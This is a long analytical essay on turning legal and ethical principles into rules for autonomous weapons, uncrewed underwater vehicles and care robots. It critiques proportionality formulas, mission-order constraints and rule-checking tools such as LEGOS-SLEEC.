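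Formula 3 does improve on the governor in one respect, because it compares all the options before choosing. In the convoy scenario, it would compare the guided bomb with the missile, which the governor never evaluated. If stopping the convoy is worth 100, the bomb, with its 90% chance of success, has an expected advantage of 90, and the missile, with its 20% chance, has 20. If the bomb would kill two people in the parked taxi and the missile nobody, formula 3 selects the missile. If the missile would kill one of them, its ratio of deaths to expected advantage is 0.05 against the bomb's 0.02, and formula 3 selects the bomb.

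### The 2023 version

Zurek and colleagues replaced harm with Civ, the value for civilian well-being, which they describe as inversely proportional to harm. All quantities are now expected values. In words, the new tests are:

1. An option passes the target test if no other option has an equal advantage and a higher Civ.
2. It passes the proportionality test if MA ≤ p × Civ.
3. It passes the minimisation test if no other option has a higher MA × Civ.

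The first test no longer has an "else" branch, so targets of different importance both pass, as they should. But it now requires the advantages to be exactly equal, whereas the law applies when they are "similar". A target with an advantage of 100 and a harm of 30 would pass even if another had an advantage of 99 and a harm of 5. Estimates on a continuous scale will almost never be equal, so the test will rarely exclude anything.

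The first test also has no effect on the outcome, because an option must pass every test, and any option with a positive advantage that passes the third test also passes the first. If another option had the same advantage and a higher Civ, its product would also be higher, and the original option would have failed the third test.

The proportionality test has a worse fault. To try it with numbers, let Civ be 100 divided by the harm, and let p be 2:

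| Advantage | Harm | Civ | p × Civ | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3.3 | 6.7 | No |
| 20 | 8 | 12.5 | 25 | Yes |
| 30 | 8 | 12.5 | 25 | No |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

Raising the advantage from 20 to 30 while the harm stays the same makes a legal attack illegal. The attack in the last row passes even though it does enormous harm for almost no advantage. Reversing the inequality would not help, because greater harm would then make an attack easier to justify. The correct translation of the 2022 rule is a product, MA × Civ ≥ 100/p, with 0.5 for p as before. The article's text describes p as the ratio that separates excessive harm from acceptable harm, so the error in its formula is probably a slip in the notation, though a serious one for an engineer who copied it.

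The minimisation test keeps the old ranking. Option A scores 333 and option B scores 250, so A still wins. The only change is that tied options now all pass, whereas the 2022 formula selected none of them.

Averaging creates another problem if Civ is the inverse of harm, for example 100 divided by harm. An attack that is certain to cause a harm of 10 then has a Civ of 10. An attack with an even chance of causing a harm of 1 or 99 has an expected harm of 50, but its Civ is either 100 or about 1, which averages to about 50. If both attacks offer equal advantages, the minimisation test favours the second by a factor of five. A designer can avoid this by averaging the harm before converting it to Civ.

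### Applying every test at once

Zurek and colleagues apply the tests for choice of target, proportionality, minimisation, the commander's goals and the weapons treaties in parallel. An option must pass all of them, and the program ranks those that do by military advantage. If no option passes, they conclude that no attack could both achieve the goals and comply with the law.

That conclusion does not always follow. Suppose the commander's goal is to keep harm to 10 or less. Option A, with a harm of 30, fails the goal test. Option B, with a harm of 8, meets the goal and is proportionate under the 2022 rule, but it fails the minimisation test because A has a better ratio. The program therefore reports that no attack is lawful, although B is. An option with a banned weapon could cause the same error by outscoring all the lawful options and then failing the treaty test. The program can avoid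 this error by first removing the unacceptable options and then comparing only those that remain.

These errors make the system hold fire, which is the safer way to fail. They also mean that the final ranking has little effect, because only options with equal scores pass the minimisation test.

The 2022 paper left verification of its model to later work, proposing statistical tests for the learned modules and formal and legal checks for the rules. Another 2022 paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* by Zurek, Mohajeriparizi, Kwik and van Engers, presented a formal model with an experimental verification. Running a program can expose a reversed inequality, but it can't establish what p should be.

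### What a reasonable commander would accept

Neither paper gives a value for p, and the law has no such number. The legal standard is the weight that "a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances would accord" to the harm and the advantage. Zurek and colleagues take this wording from Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019). An attack is lawful as long as the commander's balancing was not unreasonable, and reasonable commanders can disagree.

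Zurek and colleagues point out that some comparisons are easy, since any commander would rather cause five civilian deaths than ten. They are less sure whether a health worker's death is graver than a farmer's, or whether destroying a museum with its art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests inside. If the enemy's high command met in one of these buildings, two reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack it. Neither could say how much weight they gave each additional staff officer killed or waiter injured.

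A single threshold fits this standard poorly. If reasonable commanders draw the line anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7, a program with p at 0.7 would approve attacks that most of them would refuse, and one with p at 0.4 would refuse attacks that the law allows. Either setting may be defensible, but choosing between them is a policy decision. Zurek and colleagues also describe people's preferences as partial orderings, meaning that some pairs of outcomes have no ranking. A program that uses real numbers ranks every pair, so it has to choose between the museum and the hotel even where a person would say that they can't be compared.

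The two papers therefore leave the weights open, and the 2023 paper suggests that researchers might infer them from many past cases. CFHU, the Canadian support organisation of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, describes an experiment that suggests this will be difficult. Experts and non-experts judged which attacks were legitimate and proportionate, and the experts disagreed. The level of agreement differed widely between Americans and non-Americans, among academics as well as officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American ones. A program that learned its weights from one army's decisions would probably give the wrong answers for another army.

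Lawyers also disagree about individual weights. Provost and Wijenayake (2024), in *Collateral kids*, argue that harm to a child must count for more than harm to an adult. Suppose an attack has an advantage of 100 and would harm 40 people, 15 of them children. With p at 0.5 and equal weights, the ratio is 0.40 and the attack is legal. If each child counts double, the ratio rises to 0.55 and the attack is illegal.

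The definition of harm is also unsettled. Chatham House (2018), the London policy institute, includes disease and damage to the natural environment in its analysis of proportionality. It sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though such harm is hard to identify and measure. *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* presents two models that learn proportionality judgements by trial and error, one that counts only physical damage and one that also counts psychological harm.

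Most of the legal judgement in the Dutch model is therefore made in assigning the scores, before the formulas apply. Zurek and colleagues call the scoring functions the key technical and moral challenge and perhaps the most controversial element of their approach. They see two ways to produce the scores. A commander can score the options, which keeps a person in the decision but makes the machine little more than a calculator. Alternatively, the system can score them, in which case human judgement enters only through the programmers' formulas or the annotators' labels. They leave open whether this indirect influence amounts to human control.

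### Schieman's three difficulties

Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, doubts that formulas can capture the task of following the law. His paper *LAWS and the Law* (2022) responds to Arkin's argument that armed robots need only obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. (LAWS stands for "lethal autonomous weapon systems".) Schieman argues that soldiers who break these laws are nearly always able to understand them, and that machines so far are not. He describes three difficulties that a machine would have to overcome.

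Laws vary in several ways. Some are as specific as a computer command and leave no doubt about when they apply. Others are as general as "treat people with respect" and imply many narrower rules. Laws can forbid, require or permit, and their authority comes from different sources. People sense these differences without defining them, but a programmer has to define them.

The three formulas leave out some kinds of rule. Each formula is a filter that compares two estimates and accepts or rejects an option. The duty to warn civilians does not fit this form. Kwik and colleagues include it in their account of the targeting cycle, but no module in either paper issues a warning.

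The second difficulty is that legal texts depend on words whose meanings shift, such as "proportionate", "necessary", "reasonable" and "suffering". Schieman's example is Article 57(4), which requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. A demanding reading of "reasonable" makes the rule very restrictive, while a lax one makes it restrict almost nothing. He cites psychological research suggesting that people use the word with social norms in mind, which vary between communities. In the Dutch model, p and the weights have to represent these meanings, so changing p from 0.2 to 0.7 in effect makes formula 2 a different law.

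The third, which Schieman calls the global reasoning problem, is that people rarely apply a rule on its own. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing or wounding enemies "treacherously". Lawyers read this as a ban on assassination, which nobody could deduce from the sentence alone, and the US Army's field manual of 1956 adopts that reading. His other example involves two rules in tension. The first Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles that were evacuating the wounded, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Whether such a rule strikes the right balance depends on the Convention's purpose and the situation as well as the text.

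The model supports little reasoning of this kind. Its treaty module compares an option's characteristics, such as the type of ammunition, with a list of forbidden ones. Zurek and colleagues recognise that some treaties allow a weapon only in certain circumstances, but they do not work out how the module would handle such treaties.

Schieman considers the reply that a machine needs only to act lawfully, whether or not it follows rules in any deeper sense. He is partly sympathetic, but he doubts that a program trained on examples of lawful attacks would learn the law. It might learn a rule close to "never target civilians" but with exceptions, and nobody could find this out by inspecting the program. Such programs also perform badly on cases unlike their training examples.

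This supports the division that Kwik and colleagues propose, since their legal rules are explicit and anyone can read them. But the objection also applies to the learned estimates, since a scoring module trained without examples of schools in converted warehouses may score the harm too low.

### The commander's responsibility

Schieman and the Dutch researchers do not cite one another. Schieman's essay appeared in February 2024, a year after the revised model, in a journal issue dated spring 2022. The 2023 paper still contains a partial answer to him, that the law binds the commander and not the machine. Zurek and colleagues cite a broad consensus that commanders remain legally responsible for the tasks they delegate. The commander must know how reliable the system is, predict roughly how it will behave, consider how the enemy might disrupt it, and limit where and when it operates. On this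 view, the human decision is made when the system is deployed rather than at the moment of attack.

If a human follows the rules, the machine need not understand the law. A commander who sends an underwater weapon into waters without civilian traffic has already dealt with much of what Schieman describes. This argument is weaker when the machine has a wider range of tasks. A commander who lets the machine choose among targets in a city must rely on weights that someone else chose, for situations that nobody has listed in advance. Someone is then responsible for any mistake, but that does not make a mistake less likely.

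### Numbers and judgement

The same group has worked on the gaps in other papers. A working paper by Zurek, Woodcock, Pacholska and van Engers, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law* (January 2022), had already applied a weighting model to software that advises a human commander, and discussed how such software fits with the reasonable commander standard. *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024) addresses how to combine the uncertainty of an attack with the scoring of its results, the step at which the 2023 formulas can rank a dangerous gamble above a safer option. Uncertainty was also a major topic at a May 2025 symposium of lawyers and engineers on the future of warfare, according to the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

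Other writers object to the numbers themselves. A policy note from HCSS (2025), a strategic studies centre in The Hague, warns that AI targeting tools may reduce proportionality to a calculation and push aside the ethical and legal reasoning it requires. The concern applies even when a human makes the final decision, because a commander who sees "0.30, legal" on a screen may stop thinking about the 30. The Asser Institute's *New Publication on Human Machine Interaction, Human Agency, and Proportionality* (2023) announced an article by Woodcock, a co-author of the working paper, on how decision-support systems affect legal reasoning and human agency.

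Critics of these formulas tend to overlook how easy they are to test. Anyone can put in a few numbers and find that a formula ranks the more harmful option higher, which is much harder to do with a commander's intuition or a neural network. That is a good reason to write the rules down, but not a good reason to let a machine apply them.

Kwik (2026) has since emphasised the obstacles in *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation given in Brussels in June 2026. He lists "difficulties in translating IHL into concrete specifications" among the problems. He connects these difficulties with abstract principles and a lack of legal expertise, and warns that they can result in systems with unlawful features. He also names dependence on context as a problem.

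## Constraints carried inside a mission order

The ethical governor checks each attack when the robot proposes it. Don Brutzman, Duane Davis, Curtis Blais and Robert McGhee at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, instead write the rules into the mission order, and a human approves the whole order before the vehicle leaves. They developed this approach mainly for underwater vehicles, which are often out of contact because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, claim that humans can ethically supervise autonomous systems "without constant communications". Their orders can include no-go zones, time limits and permissions that a vehicle must obtain before it acts.

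### A vehicle organised like a submarine crew

The Rational Behavior Model is a design for a vehicle's control software, with three levels that correspond to the crew of a submarine:

| Level | Counterpart on a submarine | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Commanding officer | Picks the next goal from the mission order |
| Tactical | Watch officers | Carries out a goal, such as searching an area |
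| Execution | Junior crew | Steers and operates the sensors |

The strategic level starts one goal and waits for the tactical level to report "success", "failure" or "constraint". "Constraint" means that the vehicle would break a rule if it continued. According to Brutzman and colleagues, it can also mean that time has run out or that the vehicle can't tell whether it has succeeded.

The group first used only two results and counted a blocked goal as a failure. A vehicle would then respond the same way whether it was about to break a rule or its search had found nothing. The third result lets the planner choose a different response.

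### One mission, branch by branch

The group's standard example is an underwater survey with five goals. The order names the next goal for each result:

| Goal | After success | After failure | After a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 4 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 |
| 4. Meet vehicle 2 in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
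| 5. Return to base | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The team's test runs include the constraint branches of goals 1, 4 and 5. The table entries for goals 2 and 3 are based on the assumption that the vehicle goes to the meeting, as it does after goal 1.

The planner attaches constraints to single goals or to the whole mission:

- Throughout the mission, the vehicle must know its position to within a set accuracy, its safety equipment must work, and it must be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres.
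- During goals 1 to 3, all its mission systems must work.
- During goals 1 to 4, it must stay at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep.

Another constraint keeps the vehicle at least 1,000 metres from any surface vessel it detects.

If everything succeeds, the vehicle searches Area A, takes its sample, searches Area B, meets vehicle 2 and goes home. If it doesn't finish searching Area A, it skips the sample and moves on to Area B. If it can't get the sample, it goes straight home, skipping Area B and the meeting. An officer who reads the table before launch might ask why a missing sample cancels the meeting and how long vehicle 2 will wait, which is much easier than working out afterwards why the vehicle never arrived.

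If the sonar breaks down during the search of Area A, the tactical level reports "constraint", because all mission systems must work during goals 1 to 3. The vehicle then goes to the meeting, where this rule no longer applies, and returns to base. Treating the breakdown as a failure would send it to Area B, where the same rule would stop it again.

A navigation fault has a worse outcome because the constraint on navigation accuracy covers the whole mission. The vehicle stops the search, then tries to go to the meeting and after that to return to base, but the constraint blocks both. The mission ends in "abort", as in one of the team's test runs. Someone must decide in advance what the vehicle physically does then, since surfacing could put it in front of a ship and staying down could mean losing it. A planner who sees this run in testing might relax the accuracy rule for the journey home.

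This kind of order also specifies what the vehicle should do next, whereas the governor can only withhold an attack. It resembles a duty with a fallback, such as "search Area A, and if you can't, search Area B". The order does not guarantee that the vehicle will fulfil any of these duties.

### Testing every run

The group calls the combination of a mission order and the short program that executes it a Mission Execution Automaton. The program's main part is a function δ that gives the next goal from the current goal and its result:

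δ(goal, result) = next goal.

For example, δ(1, constraint) = 4. The program doesn't depend on who supplies the result, so a person can take the place of the vehicle. In one version, written in Prolog, the program outputs "Search Area A" and the tester types "succeed", "fail" or "constraint". The program is 14 lines of code, and the survey mission is 28.

Because this mission has no loops, the number of possible runs is finite and easy to count. Let R(g) be the number of runs that start at goal g. Goal 5 can end in three ways, so R(5) = 3. Working backwards through the table:

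- R(4) = 3 × R(5) = 9
- R(3) = 3 × R(4) = 27
- R(2) = R(3) + R(5) + R(4) = 39
- R(1) = R(2) + R(3) + R(4) = 75

One person could go through all 75 runs before approving the order. A mission of n goals without loops has at most 3ⁿ runs, or 6,561 for eight goals. At that size a computer has to test the runs, and the person approving the order sees only a summary. Checking the 24 arrows of an eight-goal diagram is still easy, but it shows only that the software follows the diagram. To find out whether the diagram does what the commander wants, someone must think about whole runs, as with the fault in navigation.

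The group turned to fixed diagrams after using logical inference on its first vehicle, Phoenix, in the 1990s. Phoenix started a mission by trying to prove, from a set of rules and facts, that it could carry out the mission. It completed its missions in the water, but the researchers could not show that it would behave correctly in general. They also worried that a contradiction among the rules could make its behaviour unpredictable, a form of the deontic explosion problem. With a fixed diagram, a bad instruction affects only the runs that reach it.

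Exhaustive testing covers only the strategic level. A search of an unmapped area is itself a loop of moving forward, looking around and backing out of dead ends, and nobody can test it on every possible seabed. The group therefore sets a time limit, after which the tactical level reports that the goal has failed and the mission continues along a tested branch. The time limit stops a search that would never end, but it doesn't catch one that wrongly reports success.

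*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the group's earlier ban on loops at the strategic level by allowing loops that have time limits. Loops are useful when a vehicle must keep watching a lifeboat or warning off pirates, but they make exhaustive testing harder. If a goal can repeat up to 20 times, a tester must consider what happens after each repetition, including the fuel used and the time left.

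### Matching the order to the vehicle

An order can have sensible branches and still be wrong for a particular vehicle. The Mission Execution Ontology is a formal vocabulary of missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, with rules about how they fit together. The group wrote it in OWL, the successor to the language that KAoS used. A reasoner, a program that draws conclusions from such rules, applies them to an order before launch. Several rules concern the form of the diagram:

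- A mission starts with exactly one goal.
- Each goal has at most one next goal for each result.
- No goal may follow itself, even by way of other goals.
- A constraint on the mission applies to all its goals.

The group could not express the rule against loops in OWL in a general form, so separate software has to check it.

Other rules concern the vehicle. "canExecute" links a vehicle to a goal it can carry out, and "canIdentify" links it to a constraint it can recognise when it is about to break it. A vehicle V can perform a mission M only if both of these hold:

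- for every goal G in M, canExecute(V, G);
- for every constraint C on M, canIdentify(V, C).

A vehicle that detects ships only within 3,000 metres can't perform the survey, and the planner should find this out before the mission begins. The ethical governor didn't check whether a drone could detect what its rules referred to, so a drone could carry a rule about cemeteries without being able to recognise one.

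This check is less reliable than it looks because OWL treats missing information as unknown, not false. Suppose the planner records that the vehicle can perform the survey, but nobody has recorded how far it can detect ships. The reasoner doesn't report the gap, and can conclude from the rule above that the vehicle can detect ships at 5,000 metres. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that rules meant to restrict a mission sometimes lead the reasoner to draw new conclusions instead. They were exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data are complete and well formed, as a remedy. Until planners have a remedy, they need to check separately that someone has recorded and tested every capability.

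Checking an order against the ontology also doesn't show whether its instructions are right. The order for a search goal can specify a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres, a range of depths and a required 0.8 probability of finding the target. If the planner types a maximum depth of 75 metres instead of 50, the order is still well formed, and the vehicle may be able to execute it.

Planners write these orders in the group's Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a text format that people and vehicles can both read. The commander is meant to approve the same instructions the vehicle executes. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes programs that convert the orders into other languages so that many kinds of robot can use them. Each converter could introduce differences between the approved order and the executed one, so it needs as much testing as the mission.

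### What the group tested at sea and in simulation

The group's experience with real vehicles is long, but its sea trials came before its work on ethical constraints:

| Trial | Setting | Results that could change the course of the mission | Run-time ethical constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 1990s | Test tank and Monterey Bay | None | No |
| Aries, 2000s | Monterey Bay | Success or failure | No |
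| Sailor overboard, by 2020 | Simulation, with people entering the results | Success, failure or constraint | Yes |

Brutzman and colleagues report that they tested all possible outcomes of the missions for Aries, an underwater vehicle about eight feet long, and so proved that the programming was correct. This is good evidence that small mission diagrams work at sea, but not that a vehicle there recognises when it is about to break a rule and takes the right branch, because Aries had no such rules.

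In the sailor overboard mission, a drone or unmanned boat finds a person in the water and stays nearby until rescuers arrive, without getting in their way. The group ran the mission's eight phases in simulation, with a human team member in place of the vehicle's software. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues still listed field experiments and automatic testing of every possible run, for all of their missions, as future work. In a 2022 paper, they credited the framework with "tested operational maturity", which is fair for its older parts but too generous for the constraints.

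### Approval in place of contact

According to the Naval Postgraduate School's project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, the project aims to give commanders confidence that vehicles will do what they are told and will not do what they are forbidden to do. Before launch, the commander settles the goals, the constraints and the response to each result, and takes responsibility for them. At sea, the vehicle must judge whether it has reached a goal and whether it is about to break a constraint. Brutzman and colleagues say that their model doesn't contain the conditions for these judgements and that developers must describe those conditions separately. They also assume that the vehicle understands its surroundings well enough to recognise an imminent breach.

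The approach handles some surprises well. If an unexpected current keeps the vehicle out of Area A, the vehicle doesn't need to identify the cause. It reports a failure or runs out of time, then takes the step the commander has already approved for that result. Every goal must end in one of three results, so the vehicle always has a next step, even if it is only to abort.

Other surprises trigger no response from the vehicle. Suppose divers are working in Area A. The constraints mention shipping lanes and surface vessels but not divers, so the vehicle can search among them without breaking a rule, then report success. The ethical governor has the same weakness when its evidence omits a protected site, but an operator in contact with the drone might notice. Nobody is watching the search vehicle, so the commander may not learn about the divers until it returns.

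Brutzman and colleagues compare this arrangement to mission command, the military practice of giving subordinates a purpose and leaving them to carry it out when communications fail. The comparison overstates the vehicle's abilities, because mission command depends on subordinates who understand the commander's intent and use their initiative when the plan no longer fits. A human diver sent to survey Area A would keep away from other divers without being ordered to, but the vehicle follows a diagram. The group considers this an advantage, because a commander can take responsibility only for behaviour he or she can foresee.

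The claim is hardest to defend when the vehicle is armed. In another of the group's four naval missions, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit the radio signals of a warship. A vehicle that reacted immediately to the signals would attack the hospital ship, which would be a war crime. The group's mission requires the vehicle to first compare the signals with other evidence about the ship, and a human must confirm the identification and permit the use of force. Without permission, the vehicle reports the threat and looks for the real enemy.

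A vehicle that needs human permission to fire must be able to reach that human. If the link is down, the vehicle holds fire, which is right for the hospital ship but could leave a merchant crew undefended in the pirate mission. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that a single missing message can amount to a loss of control over lethal force. They propose digital signatures to verify who sent an order and a shared record that reveals gaps in the messages. These would help against forged orders and in later investigations, but they would not get a message to a vehicle that is out of reach.

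They also allow a human to authorise force in advance and store the authorisation in the vehicle. The vehicle could then stay out of contact for the whole mission, but no human would see the ship before the vehicle fired. The hospital ship's safety would depend on the vehicle's own ability to see through the decoy.

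## Rules for care robots and checks on the rules themselves

The survey vehicle's constraints mostly concern things that instruments can measure, such as depth and distance. A robot that helps people at home also needs rules about privacy, consent and distress, and lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users may all want a say in them. In 2022 Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for turning broad principles into such rules, which they called SLEEC rules, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". Researchers in York, Toronto and elsewhere have since built a formal language for the rules and tools that check them for mistakes before a robot uses them.

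*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how designers turn a principle, such as respect for a person's autonomy, into a rule. They look for something observable that can stand in for the principle, such as whether the person agrees to a call for help. They then link this stand-in to something the robot can do, such as recognising speech.

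### Building a rule one exception at a time

A rule names an event that triggers it, the response the robot owes and usually a time limit. It can also refer to "measures", facts that the robot can look up when it needs them, such as the room temperature. Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, wrote rules for a robot that helps a physically impaired person to dress and can also open the curtains. With simplified names, the curtain rule starts like this:

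`when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds`

This could expose a half-dressed user to the street, so the rule needs an exception:

`unless underdressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds`

A refusal could make a very upset person worse, so the rule has a second exception:

`unless distress > medium then OpenCurtains within 60 seconds`

The robot now opens the curtains for a dressed user and refuses an undressed one, unless that user is very distressed.

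An exception need not name a new response. The same robot must call support after a fall unless the user does not agree to the call. This exception is a dispensation, which lifts the obligation to call without forbidding the call. A prohibition has the form "not OpenCurtains within 30 minutes". Every prohibition needs a time limit so that no rule disables an action permanently. The word "otherwise" introduces a fallback for a missed deadline, like the failure branches in a mission order.

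### How an exception overrides a rule

In classical logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. Rules with exceptions are defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn a conclusion. Under such rules, a care robot opens the curtains when the user asks, refuses if the user is undressed, and opens them if the undressed user is severely distressed.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, showed that classical logic can still express these rules if a program first writes each exception into the conditions of the others. Let a stand for "the user asks", d for "the user is dressed" and h for "the user is highly distressed". Let o, n and s be the duties to open the curtains, to leave them closed and to say why. The rule becomes:

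(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

An ordinary solver can then derive the robot's duty from what the robot observes. This reasoning is hard in the worst case, but Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules at most.

The translation must specify whether a second exception can apply when the first does not. Troquard and colleagues consider the second only if the first is true, while the tool by Yaman and colleagues applies the last exception whose condition is true. Both readings give the same result for the curtains, but they can differ for a firefighting drone. The drone must sound an alarm when its camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case it has no duty. At 40°C with nobody nearby, the drone must sound the alarm under the first reading and has no duty under the second.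 *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) also argues that treating "unless" as a simple logical connective leads to inconsistencies.

Missing facts can matter as much as the order of exceptions. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the curtain rule in Prolog, which treats a fact as false if nobody has recorded it. If the robot doesn't know whether the user is dressed, it acts as if the user is undressed and leaves the curtains closed. If the programmer had chosen to record "undressed" instead of "dressed", the robot would open the curtains when it didn't know. The ethical governor's rule about cemeteries failed in this way.

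### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues give an example of two sensible rules that conflict. Their robot, a prototype from a project called ALMI, helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook, and calls for help in an emergency. Two of its rules are:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

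Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds s minutes later. The first rule requires the robot to call within 2 minutes of the alarm. If the ban lasts b minutes, the robot cannot meet this deadline without breaking the ban when s + 2 ≤ b. With a ban of 4 minutes, this happens if the alarm sounds in the first 2 minutes. If it sounds at 3 minutes, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still call in time.

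The York tools find such conflicts by translating each rule into a process, a description of the events that the rule allows at each moment. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time. The program FDR then combines two processes and explores every sequence of events that both allow. If it reaches a point where nothing can happen, or where only time can pass, the rules conflict, and FDR outputs the sequence that led there.

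Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute. This removes the conflict, because a 1-minute ban can never cover the whole 2 minutes allowed for the call. But the robot may still have to wait up to a minute before reporting a fire, and after that minute no rule stops it from calling against the user's wishes. Adding an exception for smoke to the fall rule would be better. They give the smoke alarm priority when they describe how the robot would run, but the revised rule doesn't include this, so the rules they checked differ from the ones the robot would follow.

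Another fault in the fall rule was that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious user, who cannot agree to the call. The revised ban applies only if the user is responsive, so the robot must also be able to check for a response, for example by asking "Are you okay?"

### Searching a whole set of rules

FDR compares rules in pairs, but some problems involve three or more. For example, one rule might require the robot to signal that it will open the curtains, and another might require it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Together they make a third rule, "open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request", unnecessary, though neither does so alone.

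Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, present a tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, that analyses all the rules together. It translates them into logical formulas and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies them. It looks for five problems:

- **Vacuous conflict:** triggering a rule always leads to a breach of some rule.
- **Situational conflict:** triggering a rule leads to a breach in some circumstances, as with the fall and the smoke alarm.
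- **Redundancy:** removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour.
- **Over-restrictiveness:** the rules prevent something the system is meant to do.
- **Insufficiency:** the rules allow something that people consider harmful.

The team tested the tool on nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules in small groups and reviewed them by hand before running the tool. It found no vacuous conflicts. The other results were:

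| System | Rules | Exceptions | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Over-restrictive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI home-care robot | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forest-protection robot | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Body sensors for patients | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
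| Factory robot | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Hospital triage system | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Data-protection contract checker | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Driver-attention monitor | 28 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 233 | 111 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |

These counts add up to 68 problems, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The rule writers dismissed six further warnings of insufficiency as spurious. Each analysis took less than a minute on a laptop.

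More than half of the problems were gaps, and the most common fix was to add a rule. The dressing robot had the most exceptions and only one conflict, while the driver monitor had the fewest exceptions and the most conflicts. Perhaps people who write many exceptions have already thought about how their rules conflict, but nine systems are too few to tell.

The study shows that the tool finds mistakes that survive a careful manual review, but not how many mistakes the tool misses. The tool does not cover one class of situational conflict. The study had no control group, and the rule writers also co-wrote the paper, though they worked separately from the tool's developers.

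Both kinds of tool also treat the names of events as symbols without meaning. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) give the example of two rules for a low battery, one to mute notifications and one to send the user a warning. A person would see the contradiction at once, but the checkers missed it. The formula for the curtains has the same weakness. Because o and n are separate symbols, a solver would accept both duties together unless someone adds ¬(o ∧ n). The researchers asked GPT-4 to suggest such relations between events, and it identified the one between muting and warning. Because language models make mistakes, the suggestions are checked by a logical filter and then by the rule writers.

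### Comparing a design with its rules

A veto cannot make a robot call for help. Checking the design before use partly solves this, because a model checker also examines runs in which the robot does nothing or acts too late. In an example from the ALMI project, the engineers designed the robot to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker finds a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes instead of four.

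Yaman and colleagues checked a model of the dressing robot against four rules. The rules had no conflicts or redundancies, and the design satisfied three of them. Under the fourth, if the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to agree on another attempt with the user. If they don't agree, it must call support, provided the user consents. An engineer had separately required the robot to call support within one minute of a fall. If the user falls and abandons dressing, the robot therefore calls support too early to satisfy the fourth rule.

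The ban on an early call comes from the translation, not from the text of that rule. The translation blocks any event a rule mentions until its turn comes. Under the definitions in LEGOS-SLEEC, an early call would not in itself break the rule. Yaman and colleagues suggest asking the experts whether the one-minute deadline is too strict, or treating calls after a fall and calls about dressing as separate events. Separate events seem the better choice, since few people would want a robot to delay help after a fall because of a rule about getting dressed.

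A successful check applies to the model, and it applies to the robot only if the robot's program behaves as the model does. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot fully verify systems that keep learning during use.

### What the rule writers must get right

Reversing the priorities in the curtain rule would make the robot always refuse an undressed user's request, however distressed they are. The new rule would be just as consistent, and a design could follow it perfectly. A consistency check therefore cannot settle which version to use, because the choice depends on whether privacy or distress matters more.

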